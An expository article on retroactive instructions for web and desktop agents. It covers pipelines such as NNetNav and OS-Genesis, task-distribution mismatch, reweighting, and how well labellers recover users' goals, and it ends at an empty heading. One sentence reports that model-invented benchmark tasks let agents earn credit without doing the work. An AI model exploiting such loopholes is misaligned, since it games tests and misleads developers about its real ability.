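# Do agent instructions written after the fact resemble what people ask for?

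## What is a retroactive instruction, and what should it be compared with?

A web agent is a program, built around a language model, that operates websites on a person's behalf. A computer-use agent does the same with a whole desktop. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes such an agent as taking an instruction in ordinary language and producing actions on a screen. The agent works in a loop. It receives the current screen, as a picture or as a text outline of the page's links, buttons and fields, and picks one action. The site responds with a new screen, and the agent picks again. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of practice websites for testing agents, which allow twelve simple actions, such as clicking, typing, scrolling, switching tabs and going to an address.

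A retroactive instruction is a task description that a language model writes for actions it has already seen. The model reads a trajectory, which is the recorded sequence of screens and actions from one session. Sessions usually start with someone's instruction, but a program can also click around an online shop without a task, and a model can afterwards write one that those clicks would have completed. Developers use retroactive instructions to train agents, and people then give those agents tasks of their own, so it matters in practice how similar the two kinds of instruction are.

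### Why an agent needs pairs

A general-purpose language model does not know most websites in detail. It may not know where a particular shop keeps its returns form, and Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *NNetNav* that finding out during the task can take a lot of exploration. The common remedy is to give the model worked examples, each pairing an instruction with a trajectory that carries it out. The trajectory is then said to fulfil the instruction.

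In training, a pair breaks up into as many exercises as it has steps. The model receives the instruction, the steps so far and the current screen, and has to produce the action that came next in the recording. Training then adjusts the model to make that action more probable. In symbols, it minimises

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | g, hₜ)

where g is the instruction, hₜ is everything on record up to step t, aₜ is the recorded action, and π is the probability that the model gives to that action. Murty and colleagues got about 100,000 such exercises out of some 10,000 pairs.

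The instruction g appears in every term of the sum. On a shop's front page, dozens of clicks are reasonable, and only g determines which is right. The model therefore learns both how sites work and which kinds of instruction go with which kinds of behaviour. If the training instructions differ a lot from the ones people type, what the model learned about instructions may transfer poorly, even where what it learned about sites is sound.

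Usage of "trajectory" varies a little. *OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) counts the instruction as one component of an ideal trajectory, along with the screens, the actions and a short description of each step. Keeping the instruction separate from the trajectory makes it easier to ask which came first.

### Three orders of making a pair

Take a small online shop that sells lamps.

In the oldest arrangement, a person asks for something they want: "Put a desk lamp under $40 in my basket." Someone, perhaps the same person or a paid demonstrator, then searches for desk lamps, sets the price filter and adds a lamp to the basket while software records the session.

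In task-first collection, a language model plays the customer. It is given the shop's front page, sometimes with a short description of an imaginary customer, and invents a task such as "Order a desk lamp and have it gift-wrapped." An agent then attempts the task. Often another model does an outcome check by reading the recording and judging whether the agent carried out the instruction. Developers discard the pairs of instruction and recording that fail.

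Exploration-first collection starts from the clicks. An explorer, which is a program or model acting without a task from any user, types "lamp" into the search box, sorts by price, opens the third result and adds it to the basket. A labeller, the model that turns recordings into words, then writes the instruction "Add the third-cheapest lamp to the basket." NNetNav and OS-Genesis both work this way. Murty and colleagues mention earlier work in which people did the clicking and a model wrote the instructions afterwards, so those instructions are equally retroactive.

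Suppose the third-cheapest lamp happens to be a desk lamp at $35. The explorer's clicks then fulfil the labeller's instruction, and would also have fulfilled the customer's. The two instructions still do not match, because a match requires that carrying out either one always carries out the other. A different desk lamp at $38 would satisfy the customer's instruction but not the labeller's. An outcome check tests whether an instruction was fulfilled, so it cannot detect this kind of mismatch.

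### Why developers act first and write later

Human demonstrations are expensive. Sun and colleagues note that annotators have to devise the tasks and then label whole trajectories by hand, and Murty and colleagues say that covering every use of every website is a never-ending job.

Task-first collection is cheaper, but the model that writes the tasks has little information about the site, so it may write plausible tasks that can't be done. For example, it may request gift-wrapping from a lamp shop that doesn't offer it. Murty and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete the first post on a Reddit forum, which is often impossible. The model also misses tasks that can be done. Given only the front page of a code-hosting site, it could not write a question about the contributions of a particular programmer whose name appears only deep inside one project.

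*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the XLANG Lab and collaborators, reports other problems with invented tasks. A language model proposed some of the candidate tasks, which had unrealistic input files, combined unrelated operations, and gave agents ways to earn credit without doing the work. The team kept using the model for ideas but had people design the tasks.

If the explorer acts first and the labeller describes the trajectory accurately, the task must be possible, because the explorer has just done it. The explorer can also reach pages that a model could not have guessed at from the front page. But this does not show that anybody would want the result. People also ask for things that a site cannot provide, and Zhou and colleagues included unachievable tasks in WebArena for that reason, such as a request for a shop's telephone number that the shop does not list. Accurate descriptions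 of completed actions will contain no such requests.

### Task distributions

A task distribution is how often each kind of task occurs, either in a set of instructions or in use. It matters because a success rate, the share of test tasks that an agent completes, is an average over one particular distribution:

success rate = Σₖ p(k) · s(k)

Here p(k) is the share of tasks of kind k and s(k) is how often the agent completes that kind. An agent that completes 90% of product searches and 20% of returns would score 76% on a test with four searches for every return, but 34% on a test with four returns for every search. The distribution of the training pairs matters in a similar way, because more common kinds of task contribute more terms to the sum that training minimises.

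Actual gaps can be larger than this invented one. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a version of the original OSWorld, but at best 20.6% of the new tasks. The new tasks differ mainly in difficulty. The median one takes a person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld.

An earlier case involved web agents, which reportedly had success rates near 90% on a benchmark called WebVoyager. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on 300 other tasks, and even OpenAI's Operator completed only 61%. Some of the difference came from lenient or unreliable grading, but some certainly came from the tasks, because a crude program that ran one Google search and opened a result could solve 51% of a WebVoyager sample and only 22% of a sample of the new tasks.

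Agents' rankings, as well as their scores, can change with the type of task. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split 1,000 user-submitted tasks into those that resembled OSWorld's and those that did not, and ranked the agents on each group. The two rankings differed, though the same agent led both.

### Four things that get called "real"

Strictly speaking, a real request is an instruction that someone gives an agent because they want the result. Papers on agents use "real" much more loosely, for material from four sources.

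**Tasks by researchers.** WebArena contains 812 tasks, which its researchers wrote from 241 templates with slots to fill. Their guidelines asked for creative tasks that take more than one or two actions. Since anyone can think of creating an account, for example, the guidelines told contributors to add a constraint, such as making the new account identical to one on another site. The researchers also had a ChatGPT prompt for inspiration. Such a set is good for comparing agents, because every agent faces the same tasks and a program can check the outcomes. It can also represent what knowledgeable people consider plausible and worth testing. But it can't show how often people ask for anything, because the number of tasks of one kind depends on how many ways the researchers filled in a template, and the instruction to be creative steers them away from the most common requests.

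Paid annotators wrote the tasks in *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023). The project hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, showed each of them a popular website with some sample tasks, and asked for realistic, varied tasks that needed several rounds of interaction. The workers also saw ten ideas from ChatGPT, which they were told not to copy. This method draws on more people and many more sites (137), so the tasks can represent what a range of outsiders imagine doing on those sites. But a worker who proposes booking a flight has no trip to make, and the brief already determines much of what the task will look like.

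After the workers had demonstrated their tasks, the researchers compared the descriptions with the recorded actions and reworded 390 of the 2,350 they kept. Even in this human-written set, then, about one description in six got its final wording retroactively.

Later users of such data do not always keep the distinction. Xue and colleagues say their 300 tasks come from "real-world users", but 225 derive from Mind2Web or an offshoot of it, and the team wrote the other 75 itself. They also filtered out tasks with unclear or vague instructions. That filter is reasonable for a test that needs a right answer, but it makes the set useless for judging how vague people's requests are.

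On public test platforms, visitors type in their own tasks, watch two anonymous agents attempt each one, and vote. Visitors choose the subject and wording, and nobody edits their requests to suit an automated checker. Kovuru and Jannu, whose company runs one such platform, argue that a stream of submissions can follow changes in what people ask for, while a fixed task set cannot. Arena, another operator, counted 160,480 agent tasks in one week.

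However, "volunteered" needs qualifying. Of the 1,058 users in Wang and colleagues' study, 821 were paid participants from the recruitment service Prolific, and *BrowserArena* (2025) also gathered its user-submitted tasks through a Prolific survey. People who come to compare agents may also choose tasks because they make for a good comparison. Computer Agent Arena runs tasks on a cloud desktop that the platform supplies, so tasks involving a person's own mailbox or bank account are probably rarer there than in everyday life. Wang and colleagues also removed duplicate instructions, which improves the test set but makes it a less accurate record of how often people request each task.

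**Logs of products in use** come closest to real requests, and they are the only one of the four sources that can show how often people ask for each kind of thing in ordinary use. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025), for example, studies Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Its limits are typical. The users were early adopters, and the researchers left out business customers, people who had opted out of having their data kept for training, and private browsing sessions. The program that categorized requests worked from a reformulated description of each intent, not the raw text, and the published results are aggregates. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), on OpenAI's Codex, also relies on automatic classifiers, and no researcher read the messages. Outsiders can therefore learn from such studies what people's requests were about, but much less about how people worded them.

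Logs also cover only one product's customers at one time. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that existing usage studies concentrate on US-based platforms and may not represent the rest of the world. The product affects what people ask for, too. In *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026) compared Perplexity's search tool with its more autonomous agent and found that people attempted kinds of work with the agent that hardly appeared in their searches. A log records what people thought worth asking of the tool they had, which may be narrower than what they wanted done.

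### Respects in which instructions can differ

Whichever source supplies the comparison, instructions can resemble each other in subject, intent, length and ambiguity. Subject is what the task is about, such as lamps, flights or spreadsheets. Intent is the outcome the person wants, which can vary within a subject. One customer may want to buy a lamp, another to compare two and a third to return one. Length is the number of words in the instruction. Ambiguity is how much the wording leaves open. "Get me a nice lamp" allows many outcomes, including some that the person who asked would dislike.

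Difficulty is harder to define because researchers measure it in different ways. Xue and colleagues count the steps a human annotator needs, calling a task easy at five or fewer and hard at eleven or more. *OSWORLD 2.0* uses the time a person takes, and others use how often agents fail. None of these measures follows from the length of the instruction, since "Sort out my returns" is only four words but might take an afternoon.

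A set of instructions can closely resemble real requests in one of these respects and differ greatly in another, and the four sources are not equally useful for checking each one. Published product logs show subject and intent. Measuring length and ambiguity requires the actual wording, which in practice comes from benchmarks and test platforms, and measuring difficulty requires someone or something to attempt the task. There is little research on the general problem. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the environments in which developers train and test agents, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) find established methods for checking correctness but far less work on diversity, complexity and fidelity. No study seems to have compared a collection of retroactive instructions with the logs of a product in use yet. Existing comparisons match a retroactive set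 with a benchmark, for example, or a benchmark with the tasks on a test platform.

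## How does writing the instruction last change what gets written?

The way developers produce retroactive instructions determines a lot about them, including which tasks can appear at all. NNetNav and OS-Genesis, for example, give their labellers very different numbers of actions to work from. NNetNav's labeller describes sessions of up to 40 actions. The OS-Genesis labeller is given one action and guesses at a larger task it might belong to, which an agent then attempts from scratch.

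### NNetNav: labelling a long session

Murty and colleagues ran NNetNav on 15 live websites and the five practice sites of WebArena. They used one language model, Llama 3.1 70B, for every role, with a different prompt for each.

A session begins with a persona, a short description of someone who might use the site. The explorer has no task from a user, so the persona guides its actions. It has to simulate a task that such a person might perform, and to take at least four actions, because the researchers expect longer sessions to give more interesting tasks. Given the persona of a student furnishing a room, it might search the lamp shop for desk lamps, sort them by price and open the cheapest.

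After each action, the model compares the screens before and after and writes a sentence or two about what changed, for instance that the page now lists desk lamps in order of price. The labeller sees only these summaries, not the screens. It must guess the user's instruction, although no user gave one.

The pipeline runs an outcome check after every 4 actions. If the session so far fulfils the labeller's instruction, the pipeline stores the two as a training pair and the explorer continues. Otherwise, the session ends and a new one starts. Murty and colleagues reason that complex tasks break down into simpler ones, so a session progressing towards a meaningful complex task should already have completed a meaningful simple one. In a smaller experiment, this pruning ended over 60% of WebArena sessions after 16 actions.

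One session can therefore produce several overlapping pairs. The student's session might produce "Find the cheapest desk lamp" after four actions and "Put the cheapest desk lamp in the basket" after eight. About two thirds of the roughly 10,000 finished pairs have ten actions or fewer, and about a tenth have more than 20.

The explorer did not know the instruction when it acted, so some of its clicks are detours. To remove these, the model reviews the recording with the instruction and writes the action it would now take on each screen. The agent learns from these new actions instead of the explorer's. The screens stay the same, so a rewritten action may not lead to the next screen in the recording. Another prompt adds the final step, including the answer if the instruction was a question.

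For the main dataset, the researchers also had the model attempt each instruction twice more from the start, and kept the best-scoring of the three versions. Some NNetNav pairs therefore combine an instruction written after the fact with actions from an agent that already had that instruction.

### OS-Genesis: labelling a single step

The OS-Genesis explorer is a simple rule-based program that works through the buttons, links and fields of a website or phone app. It uses a language model, GPT-4o, only to fill in text boxes. Each action produces a triple of the screen before, the action and the screen after.

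GPT-4o then acts as the labeller. It receives both screenshots, with a red box around whatever the explorer clicked, and writes a low-level instruction for that one step. In Sun and colleagues' example, the instruction is to click a dropdown menu to display its options. Based on what someone could do from the new screen, GPT-4o then proposes a broader goal, which in this example is to configure the application's settings. No settings have been configured at this point, so only the low-level instruction describes actions that the labeller was shown.

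GPT-4o then attempts the broader goal, and this attempt becomes the training trajectory. Using the list of steps and the last three screens, GPT-4o also grades the attempt from 1 to 5 on how fully it completed the task and whether the steps made sense together. On a sample of trajectories, these grades agreed fairly well with human annotators' grades, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

The grade determines how often a trajectory turns up in training:

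P(i) = Rᵢ / Σₖ Rₖ

where Rᵢ is the grade of trajectory i and the sum runs over all trajectories. If there were only three, graded 5, 3 and 1, training would draw them 56%, 33% and 11% of the time. Sun and colleagues chose this over a pass mark because incomplete attempts still contain useful exploration of the app. It also means that the training set includes instructions that their trajectories do not fulfil.

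From the step where a model proposes the broader goal, OS-Genesis is much like task-first collection, except that the model has seen what one real click does. So the argument that retroactive instructions are always feasible applies far better to NNetNav than to OS-Genesis.

### A formula for the result

Murty, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *BAGEL*, describe a predecessor of NNetNav and give each part of such a pipeline a probability. Combining them shows which instructions a training set will contain. In the simplest version, without pruning or repeated attempts, a pair enters the set if the explorer produces some trajectory τ, the labeller then writes the instruction g, and the check passes the two together. Different trajectories can receive the same instruction, so the share of g in the finished set is a sum over trajectories:

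Q(g) ∝ Σ_τ explore(τ) × label(g | τ) × pass(g, τ)

Here explore(τ) is the probability that the explorer produces τ, label(g | τ) is the probability that the labeller describes τ as g, and pass(g, τ) is 1 if the check accepts the pair and 0 otherwise. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing by the total over all instructions gives each instruction's share.

The formula doesn't measure how often people want g. What people want affects the result only indirectly, through the model's predictions of what a persona would do and what an instruction sounds like.

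NNetNav's pruning makes long sessions rarer, because a session has to pass every earlier check to continue. If four in five sessions passed each check, only about a third would get through five of them and go beyond 20 actions (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). For OS-Genesis the formula needs two changes. The sum runs over single steps x, and the average grade of the attempts at g takes the place of the pass mark:

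Q(g) ∝ Σₓ click(x) × label(g | x) × grade(g)

Task-first collection follows Q(g) ∝ propose(g) × succeed(g), where propose(g) is the chance that a model proposes g and succeed(g) is the chance that an agent's attempt at g passes the check. Like exploration-first collection, it favours what the agent can already do. But it starts from a model's prediction of what people would ask for, rather than from what an explorer happens to do.

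### What the explorer reaches

If a page is four links away from the front page and the explorer picks the right link one time in five at each step, it will reach that page in one session out of 625 on average. It visits pages near the front repeatedly, because each session starts over with no record of where earlier sessions went.

NNetNav's data seem to show this pattern. In *Go-Browse*, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) sorted NNetNav's WebArena instructions by intent and found many similar tasks around pages that are easy to find, especially on the shop's administration site, which is hard to navigate. They also found disproportionately many tasks for the code-hosting site and few for the discussion forum. They were presenting a rival method, but their explanation, that independent sessions keep returning to the same places, follows directly from how NNetNav works.

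A rule-based explorer has a different bias, towards functions with many buttons. If it tries every button once, a function with ten buttons gets ten times as many triples as a function with one, however many visitors use each. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SynthAgent*, counted an average of 46 interactive elements per page on the WebArena sites, which a language model sorted into about six functions. They criticise random exploration for returning to redundant elements while neglecting important parts of a page, and their own explorer tries at most two new elements per function. This spreads the triples more evenly across functions, but visitors do not use all functions equally.

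Some tasks are out of reach because developers forbid them. Murty and colleagues barred NNetNav's explorer from logging in or submitting content on live websites, and they acknowledge that this limits the kinds of task it can find. On the practice sites, where it could log in, the tasks included posting on forums and managing orders. *OS-Helix* (2026) describes a pipeline for desktop agents that also forbids submitting forms, sending messages or changing files during exploration. Such rules are sensible on other people's websites, but people often use an agent because they want it to submit or send something.

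The explorer's smaller habits also show up in the instructions. In *BAGEL*, Murty and colleagues report that all of their flight-booking demonstrations were for December, while the dates in the test tasks were spread more evenly. NNetNav's explorer was told to use 1 to 3 January 2025 whenever it searched for flights or hotels on the live sites, so a labeller that describes those searches accurately will write many instructions for trips on those dates.

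### What the labeller writes and the check accepts

The labeller's prompt influences both the wording and the content of instructions. For websites, NNetNav's labeller prompt includes four sample instructions, such as finding the price of Apple AirPods and adding five items to a basket. All four are short commands with a definite result, so the labels very likely tend to be too.

Sun and colleagues go further in OS-Genesis. For websites, they prompt the labeller to write three types of task: finding information, getting to a particular page, and changing content or settings. They tell it to include all critical specifics, such as file names and times, and to avoid requests for summaries, such as a summary of product information. So label(g | x) should be close to zero for those requests wherever the explorer has been. A summary has no single right answer to check, which explains the rule,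 but the rule doesn't account for how often people want summaries.

Long sessions cause another problem, because an instruction that faithfully describes an agent's wandering is an odd request. In one of NNetNav's published examples, from WebArena's forum, the agent must switch a profile's language to German and its time zone to Accra, and then view the search results for an art forum. In another, it must create a software project, add a licence file and approve a merge request about verification functions. An agent can carry out both instructions, but it is hard to think of anyone who would want to give them. In NNetNav, a task can grow more complex just because the explorer moved on to something else.

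The labeller may also write one kind of question more often than another. When *BAGEL* tested an agent on answering questions from scientific papers, the synthetic questions tended to require descriptions, such as the different approaches to computing graph similarity, while the test questions required specific numbers. The agent answered none of the test questions correctly, with or without the synthetic examples, so the mismatch cannot be the only cause. *BAGEL* still attributes the failure partly to the mismatch and suggests that even sparse information about the test instructions could help.

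The outcome check then filters these instructions. NNetNav's check uses the same change summaries as the labeller, so it probably favours tasks that end in a visible change, such as adding a lamp to the basket, over tasks like carefully comparing two lamps, which might leave no trace but some scrolling. The scoring guide also allows 4 points out of 5 for a task that is more than 70% complete, so an instruction can score well even if the session didn't fully carry it out.

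Even a perfect check would show only that the trajectory fulfils the instruction. *AgentHER* (2026), a paper on relabelling failed attempts, defines a retroactive goal as valid when the recorded observations support every factual claim in it and two model judges are confident that the trajectory achieves it. The definition does not require the goal to be something a person would ask for.

Repeating the procedure can strengthen the model's influence. In BAGEL, an agent carries out the labeller's instruction and the labeller describes the new attempt. This repeats until a pair passes the check, for up to five rounds. Murty and colleagues designed this to move random trajectories towards ones that language describes well and that the agent can execute. It produces cleaner pairs and helped on their tests, but each round also replaces some of what the explorer found with what the model can easily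 describe and do.

### An invented example: four tasks at a shop

An example with invented figures shows how these biases combine. An online shop's customers ask an agent to do four kinds of task.

| Task | Share of users' requests | Share of exploration | Labelled and passed | Share of training set | Trained agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a product | 20% | 70% | 0.9 | 74% | 80% |
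| Newsletter settings | 10% | 25% | 0.8 | 24% | 60% |
| Returns | 30% | 5% | 0.4 | 2% | 10% |
| Order tracking | 40% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The explorer spends most of its time on product pages because the front page leads there. It occasionally finds the returns form, but many of those sessions stop halfway through it and fail the check. It has never bought anything, so it has no orders to track.

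Multiplying each task's share of exploration by its pass rate gives 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63 for finding a product, 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for newsletter settings, 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 for returns and 0 for order tracking. These add up to 0.85, so 15% of the sessions drop out. Dividing each product by 0.85 gives training shares of about 74%, 24%, 2% and 0%.

Now suppose that an agent trained on this set has the success rates in the last column. On test tasks drawn from the same mix as its training set, it succeeds about 74% of the time:

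0.74 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.10 + 0 × 0 ≈ 0.74

On the users' mix, the same agent succeeds 25% of the time:

0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.25

A developer who set aside some of the synthetic tasks as a test would see only the 74%.

Most of the distortion comes from exploration. A better labeller would not help much at this shop, because even if every session had received a good label and passed the check, the training shares would have been 70, 25, 5 and 0%, which is hardly closer to what customers want.

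### Why reweighting is not enough

An obvious remedy is to count the rare tasks more heavily in training. If p(k) is the users' share of task k and q(k) is its training share, each pair of kind k gets the weight

w(k) = p(k) / q(k)

The weight is about 0.27 for finding a product, 0.43 for newsletter settings and 12.75 for returns. For order tracking it is 40% divided by zero, which is undefined, and there are no examples to reweight. Reweighting can only put the other three tasks in the right proportion to one another, at 33%, 17% and 50% respectively.

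If that made the agent perfect at all three, it would still fail every order-tracking request and succeed on 60% of all requests. In practice, an agent would probably complete some order-tracking requests using skills learned on similar pages, but nothing in the training set would have taught it that task specifically.

Returns are also a problem for reweighting. Out of 10,000 exploration sessions, 8,500 would become training pairs, and only 200 of those would involve returns. Each of the 200 would have to count about 47 times as much as a product search. If all 200 involve unwanted lamps, giving them more weight still won't show the agent how to return a broken one.

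The weights also depend on p(k), the users' shares, which a developer without access to product logs does not have. Even a developer who knew the shares exactly would need new exploration to fill the gap, for example using a test account with some past orders.

### The case for acting first

The main argument for exploration-first collection is still that it produces feasible tasks, because if an instruction accurately describes completed actions, the site has already allowed them. *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report* (2026), on training data for desktop agents, describes infeasible tasks, such as opening a quarterly report that does not exist, as a common failure of synthetic data. These tasks waste attempts and can teach an agent to make up files and settings.

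Exploration also turns up names from deep inside a site. Murty and colleagues give an example of a question involving a programmer, Eric Bailey, that a task-first model could not write. People often ask about particular people, files or orders, so in this respect retroactive instructions may be closer to real requests than guesses from a front page.

Writing the instruction last also helps with collecting difficult tasks. Task-first collection normally discards failed attempts, and its check cannot easily tell an impossible task from one that was too hard for the agent, so both are lost. When the instruction comes last, an explorer can stumble on a result that the same model would not have managed on request, and the labeller can still write an instruction for it.

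However, the guarantee holds only if the description is accurate, and it does not cover goals that go beyond what the explorer did. In OS-Genesis, the site has permitted a single click, and the rest of the broader goal is a guess. Wang and colleagues report in *SynthAgent* that goals made this way often assume an option or an account state that does not exist. Their own pipeline also begins with guesses from single steps. When they switched off the part that corrects tasks based on what the agent finds, 49.2% of attempts failed. The agent was presumably at fault in some of those failures, so the figure does not measure infeasibility directly. With that part and a later clean-up of the trajectories both in place, only 3.5% failed. Some of the improvement comes from easier tasks, though, because the corrections can simplify a task when the agent gets stuck.

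A developer can also use exploration to come up with new tasks instead of describing what the explorer did. In *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration*, Ramrakhya, Szot and colleagues (2025) agree that writing feasible tasks takes knowledge that only interaction can provide, but they object that retroactive labelling ties each trajectory to one instruction. In their system, AutoPlay, a model reads the exploration as background and proposes several new tasks, which an agent then attempts. For example, after the explorer has only looked through a calendar app, the model can propose clearing next Tuesday's events. Gandhi and Neubig's system does something similar on websites, proposing tasks page by page as it maps a site. It discarded 403 proposals after recording no success in up to three attempts at each. The proposing model can therefore have information about Eric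 Bailey and still propose something that no explorer has done. But the task is no longer guaranteed to be possible, so an agent has to test each one.

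## Can a labeller tell what someone wanted from what they did?

When a program clicks around a site without a task, there is no original instruction to check the labeller's description against. But researchers can test the same skill on recordings of people who did have an instruction. They hide the instruction, show a labeller the screens and actions, and ask what the user was trying to do. Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2025) gave this test to both people and language models in *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*.

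Their recordings came from two datasets that other teams had made for training agents. The website recordings came from Mind2Web, whose tasks came from paid workers. The phone recordings came from Android in the Zoo, a filtered part of the larger Android in the Wild dataset, in which people carried out written instructions on emulated phones. Those instructions came from crowdworkers, the dataset's own researchers, language models and technical documentation. So a perfect labeller would have recovered the task someone was carrying out, which may not be something anyone wanted.

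### When two instructions ask for the same thing

If an instruction is a question, a trajectory fulfils it by bringing up the answer, even on a page full of other information. To compare two instructions, Berkovitch and colleagues say that A satisfies B if every reasonable trajectory that fulfils A would also fulfil B.

"Purchase the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" satisfies "Purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh", because anyone who has bought the earliest ticket has bought a ticket. The reverse isn't true, because a ticket for a later train would also satisfy the general instruction. Two instructions match if each satisfies the other, and partially match if only one does. Whether two instructions match can depend on the site. For example, "Find a large dining table" matches "Find a dining table for 10-12 people" if the shop classes tables of that size as large.

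One trajectory can fulfil several different instructions. Someone who books a table at a sushi restaurant may have asked for that restaurant by name, for any sushi restaurant, or for anywhere to eat in the area, and the clicks could be the same in each case. In the study, the labeller therefore has to give the most likely instruction, and the one in the dataset counts as correct.

### What people and models recovered

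Two language-processing practitioners who did not know the datasets each described 50 web and 50 Android recordings. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models in spring 2024, also described the recordings. An annotator judged 100 of each model's descriptions per dataset.

| Descriptions by | Recordings | Fulfilled by the recording | Match | Partial match | No match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Web | all | 80% | 13% | 7% |
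| People | Android | all | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | Web | 86% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | Android | 78% | 59% | 19% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Web | 87% | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Android | 88% | 57% | 26% | 17% |

Each of the models' scores is based on 100 descriptions, so chance alone could move one by about ten points, and the two models are effectively tied on Android. Both models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The human scores should stay useful for longer, because they give some idea of how much of an instruction a recording contains.

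On Android, the two people's descriptions matched each other 94% of the time but matched the original instruction only 76% of the time. They usually read the recording the same way even when the original instruction was different, so a better reader would not have helped much with those cases. On the web, the two people's descriptions matched each other about as often as they matched the original (81%).

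Even the human scores are probably inflated. Mind2Web's researchers had reworded some of their descriptions to fit the recordings, which makes the descriptions easier to recover. Berkovitch and colleagues also removed recordings that did not fulfil their instruction or that nobody could interpret properly, which made up 17% of the Android examples and about 5% of the web ones.

They also ran the models on the full test sets (1,013 web and 506 Android recordings), with GPT-4o as an automatic judge. The match rates were similar to the manual ones on the web (42% for GPT-4 and 54% for Gemini) but much lower on Android (34% and 36%). The full sets include the faulty recordings, and the judge was not very reliable. Its agreement with the human evaluation had a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.77 to 0.91 between human annotators. The judge's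 prompt also treated "buy", "add to cart" and "check out" as interchangeable, though the difference would matter to most customers.

### What leaves no trace

Some of the original instructions were impossible to recover. One was "Turn WiFi on", but the phone's WiFi was already on. The user opened the settings, saw this and stopped, so the people describing the recording wrote something like "Show WiFi settings". *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from another Android dataset, in which the instruction was to delete all emails from a certain sender and there weren't any.

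Conditions disappear from recordings in the same way. Several of the Android instructions asked the user to open an app, and to install it first if necessary. If the app was already there, the recording shows only someone opening it. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns recordings of computer work into structured procedures. These can contain sequences and loops but no choices between alternatives, because a recording shows the path someone took and usually not the ones they rejected. A labeller will have the same trouble recovering an instruction like "Buy the lamp if it's under $40, otherwise just save it".

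A recording also doesn't show why someone made a choice. In one Mind2Web session, the instruction was to book a truck with 12-inch wheels. Only one truck on the page had them, and it was also the cheapest. Both labellers wrote that the user wanted the cheapest truck, a sensible guess that fits every click. But following one instruction won't always satisfy the other, because next week the cheapest truck may have different wheels.

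In all of these cases the person had the instruction before seeing the screen, so they didn't know that the WiFi was on or that the app was installed. A labeller, who has seen how the session ended, tends to write an instruction that suits the situation the user found.

### Too much detail, or too little

GPT-4's descriptions were often too general. About 12% of its web descriptions began with "Navigate", as though the user had only wanted to get to a page. On shopping apps, it sometimes picked out an incidental step, such as logging in or declining an insurance offer. Gemini usually understood the main purpose but got dates, numbers or places wrong, or added more detail than the original had. In one case it reproduced a headset's full product title, including the colour and the list of compatible consoles.

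Both models also wrote instructions containing details the user could not have known. If the user wanted recent news about Apple stock, for example, a model that has seen the click may name the exact article. Similarly, a request for the trailer of a top-rated film became a request for the trailer of *The Dark Knight*.

This kind of error matters most for retroactive instructions. An article's title accurately describes what happened and makes the instruction easier to verify. Developers who ask labellers to be specific, as in the OS-Genesis prompts, may be encouraging this error.

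### Why an outcome check doesn't catch this

Suppose a perfect outcome check had filtered the study's descriptions and, like NNetNav's, tested only whether the recorded actions fulfilled each description. Of every 100 descriptions GPT-4 wrote for web recordings, 86 would have passed, but 42 of those 86 would not have matched the original instruction. For Gemini on the web, 29 of the 87 that passed would not have matched. On Android, the figures are 19 of 78 for GPT-4 and 31 of 88 for Gemini. So roughly a quarter to a half of the descriptions that passed would have missed what the user was asked to do.

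An agent trained on these pairs can still learn how to find an article or book a truck, because the actions do carry out the instructions. But a high pass rate is no evidence that the instructions are the ones people gave.

A stricter check is possible. Shao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HATS*, argue that when a model writes an instruction once from random exploration, it often leaves out context that an agent would need. Their system gives the instruction to an agent, which starts from the same screen, and then compares the agent's actions with the recorded ones:

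R = recorded actions with an equivalent in the replay ÷ all recorded actions

If R is below 0.7, a model adds the missing context to the instruction and the agent tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Instructions that never pass are discarded.

The explorer in the lamp shop searched for "lamp", sorted by price, opened the third result and added it to the basket. If the label is "Put a lamp in the basket", an agent might search, open the first result and add that. At most two of the four recorded actions have an equivalent, so R is no more than 0.5 and the label fails. "Add the third-cheapest lamp to the basket" would pass. The replay check thus rejects a label that a fulfilment check would have accepted, because the label is too vague to lead back to the recording. However, the vague label is much closer to what a customer might type. The replay check also doesn't penalise excessive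 detail, so an instruction that names the exact article would pass easily.

A labeller could match the original instructions more often without producing a more realistic set. Suppose that 70% of the people who book a certain sushi restaurant asked for any sushi nearby, 30% asked for the restaurant by name, and both groups made the same clicks. A labeller that always writes the more likely instruction will match 70% of the originals, the most any labeller could, but it will never name the restaurant. A labeller that picks between the two at random, in proportions of 70 to 30, would reproduce the users' mix but match only 58% of the originals (0.7² + 0.3²).

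A wrong label can still be a realistic request. "Book the cheapest truck" was the wrong answer in the study, yet plenty of people do want the cheapest truck, probably more than want 12-inch wheels. A developer who only needs plausible requests could be happy with it. But labellers' mistakes are systematic. If they always fall back on the most obvious reason for a choice, the less obvious reasons will be rarer in the training data than in real requests.

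### Smaller models and newer tests

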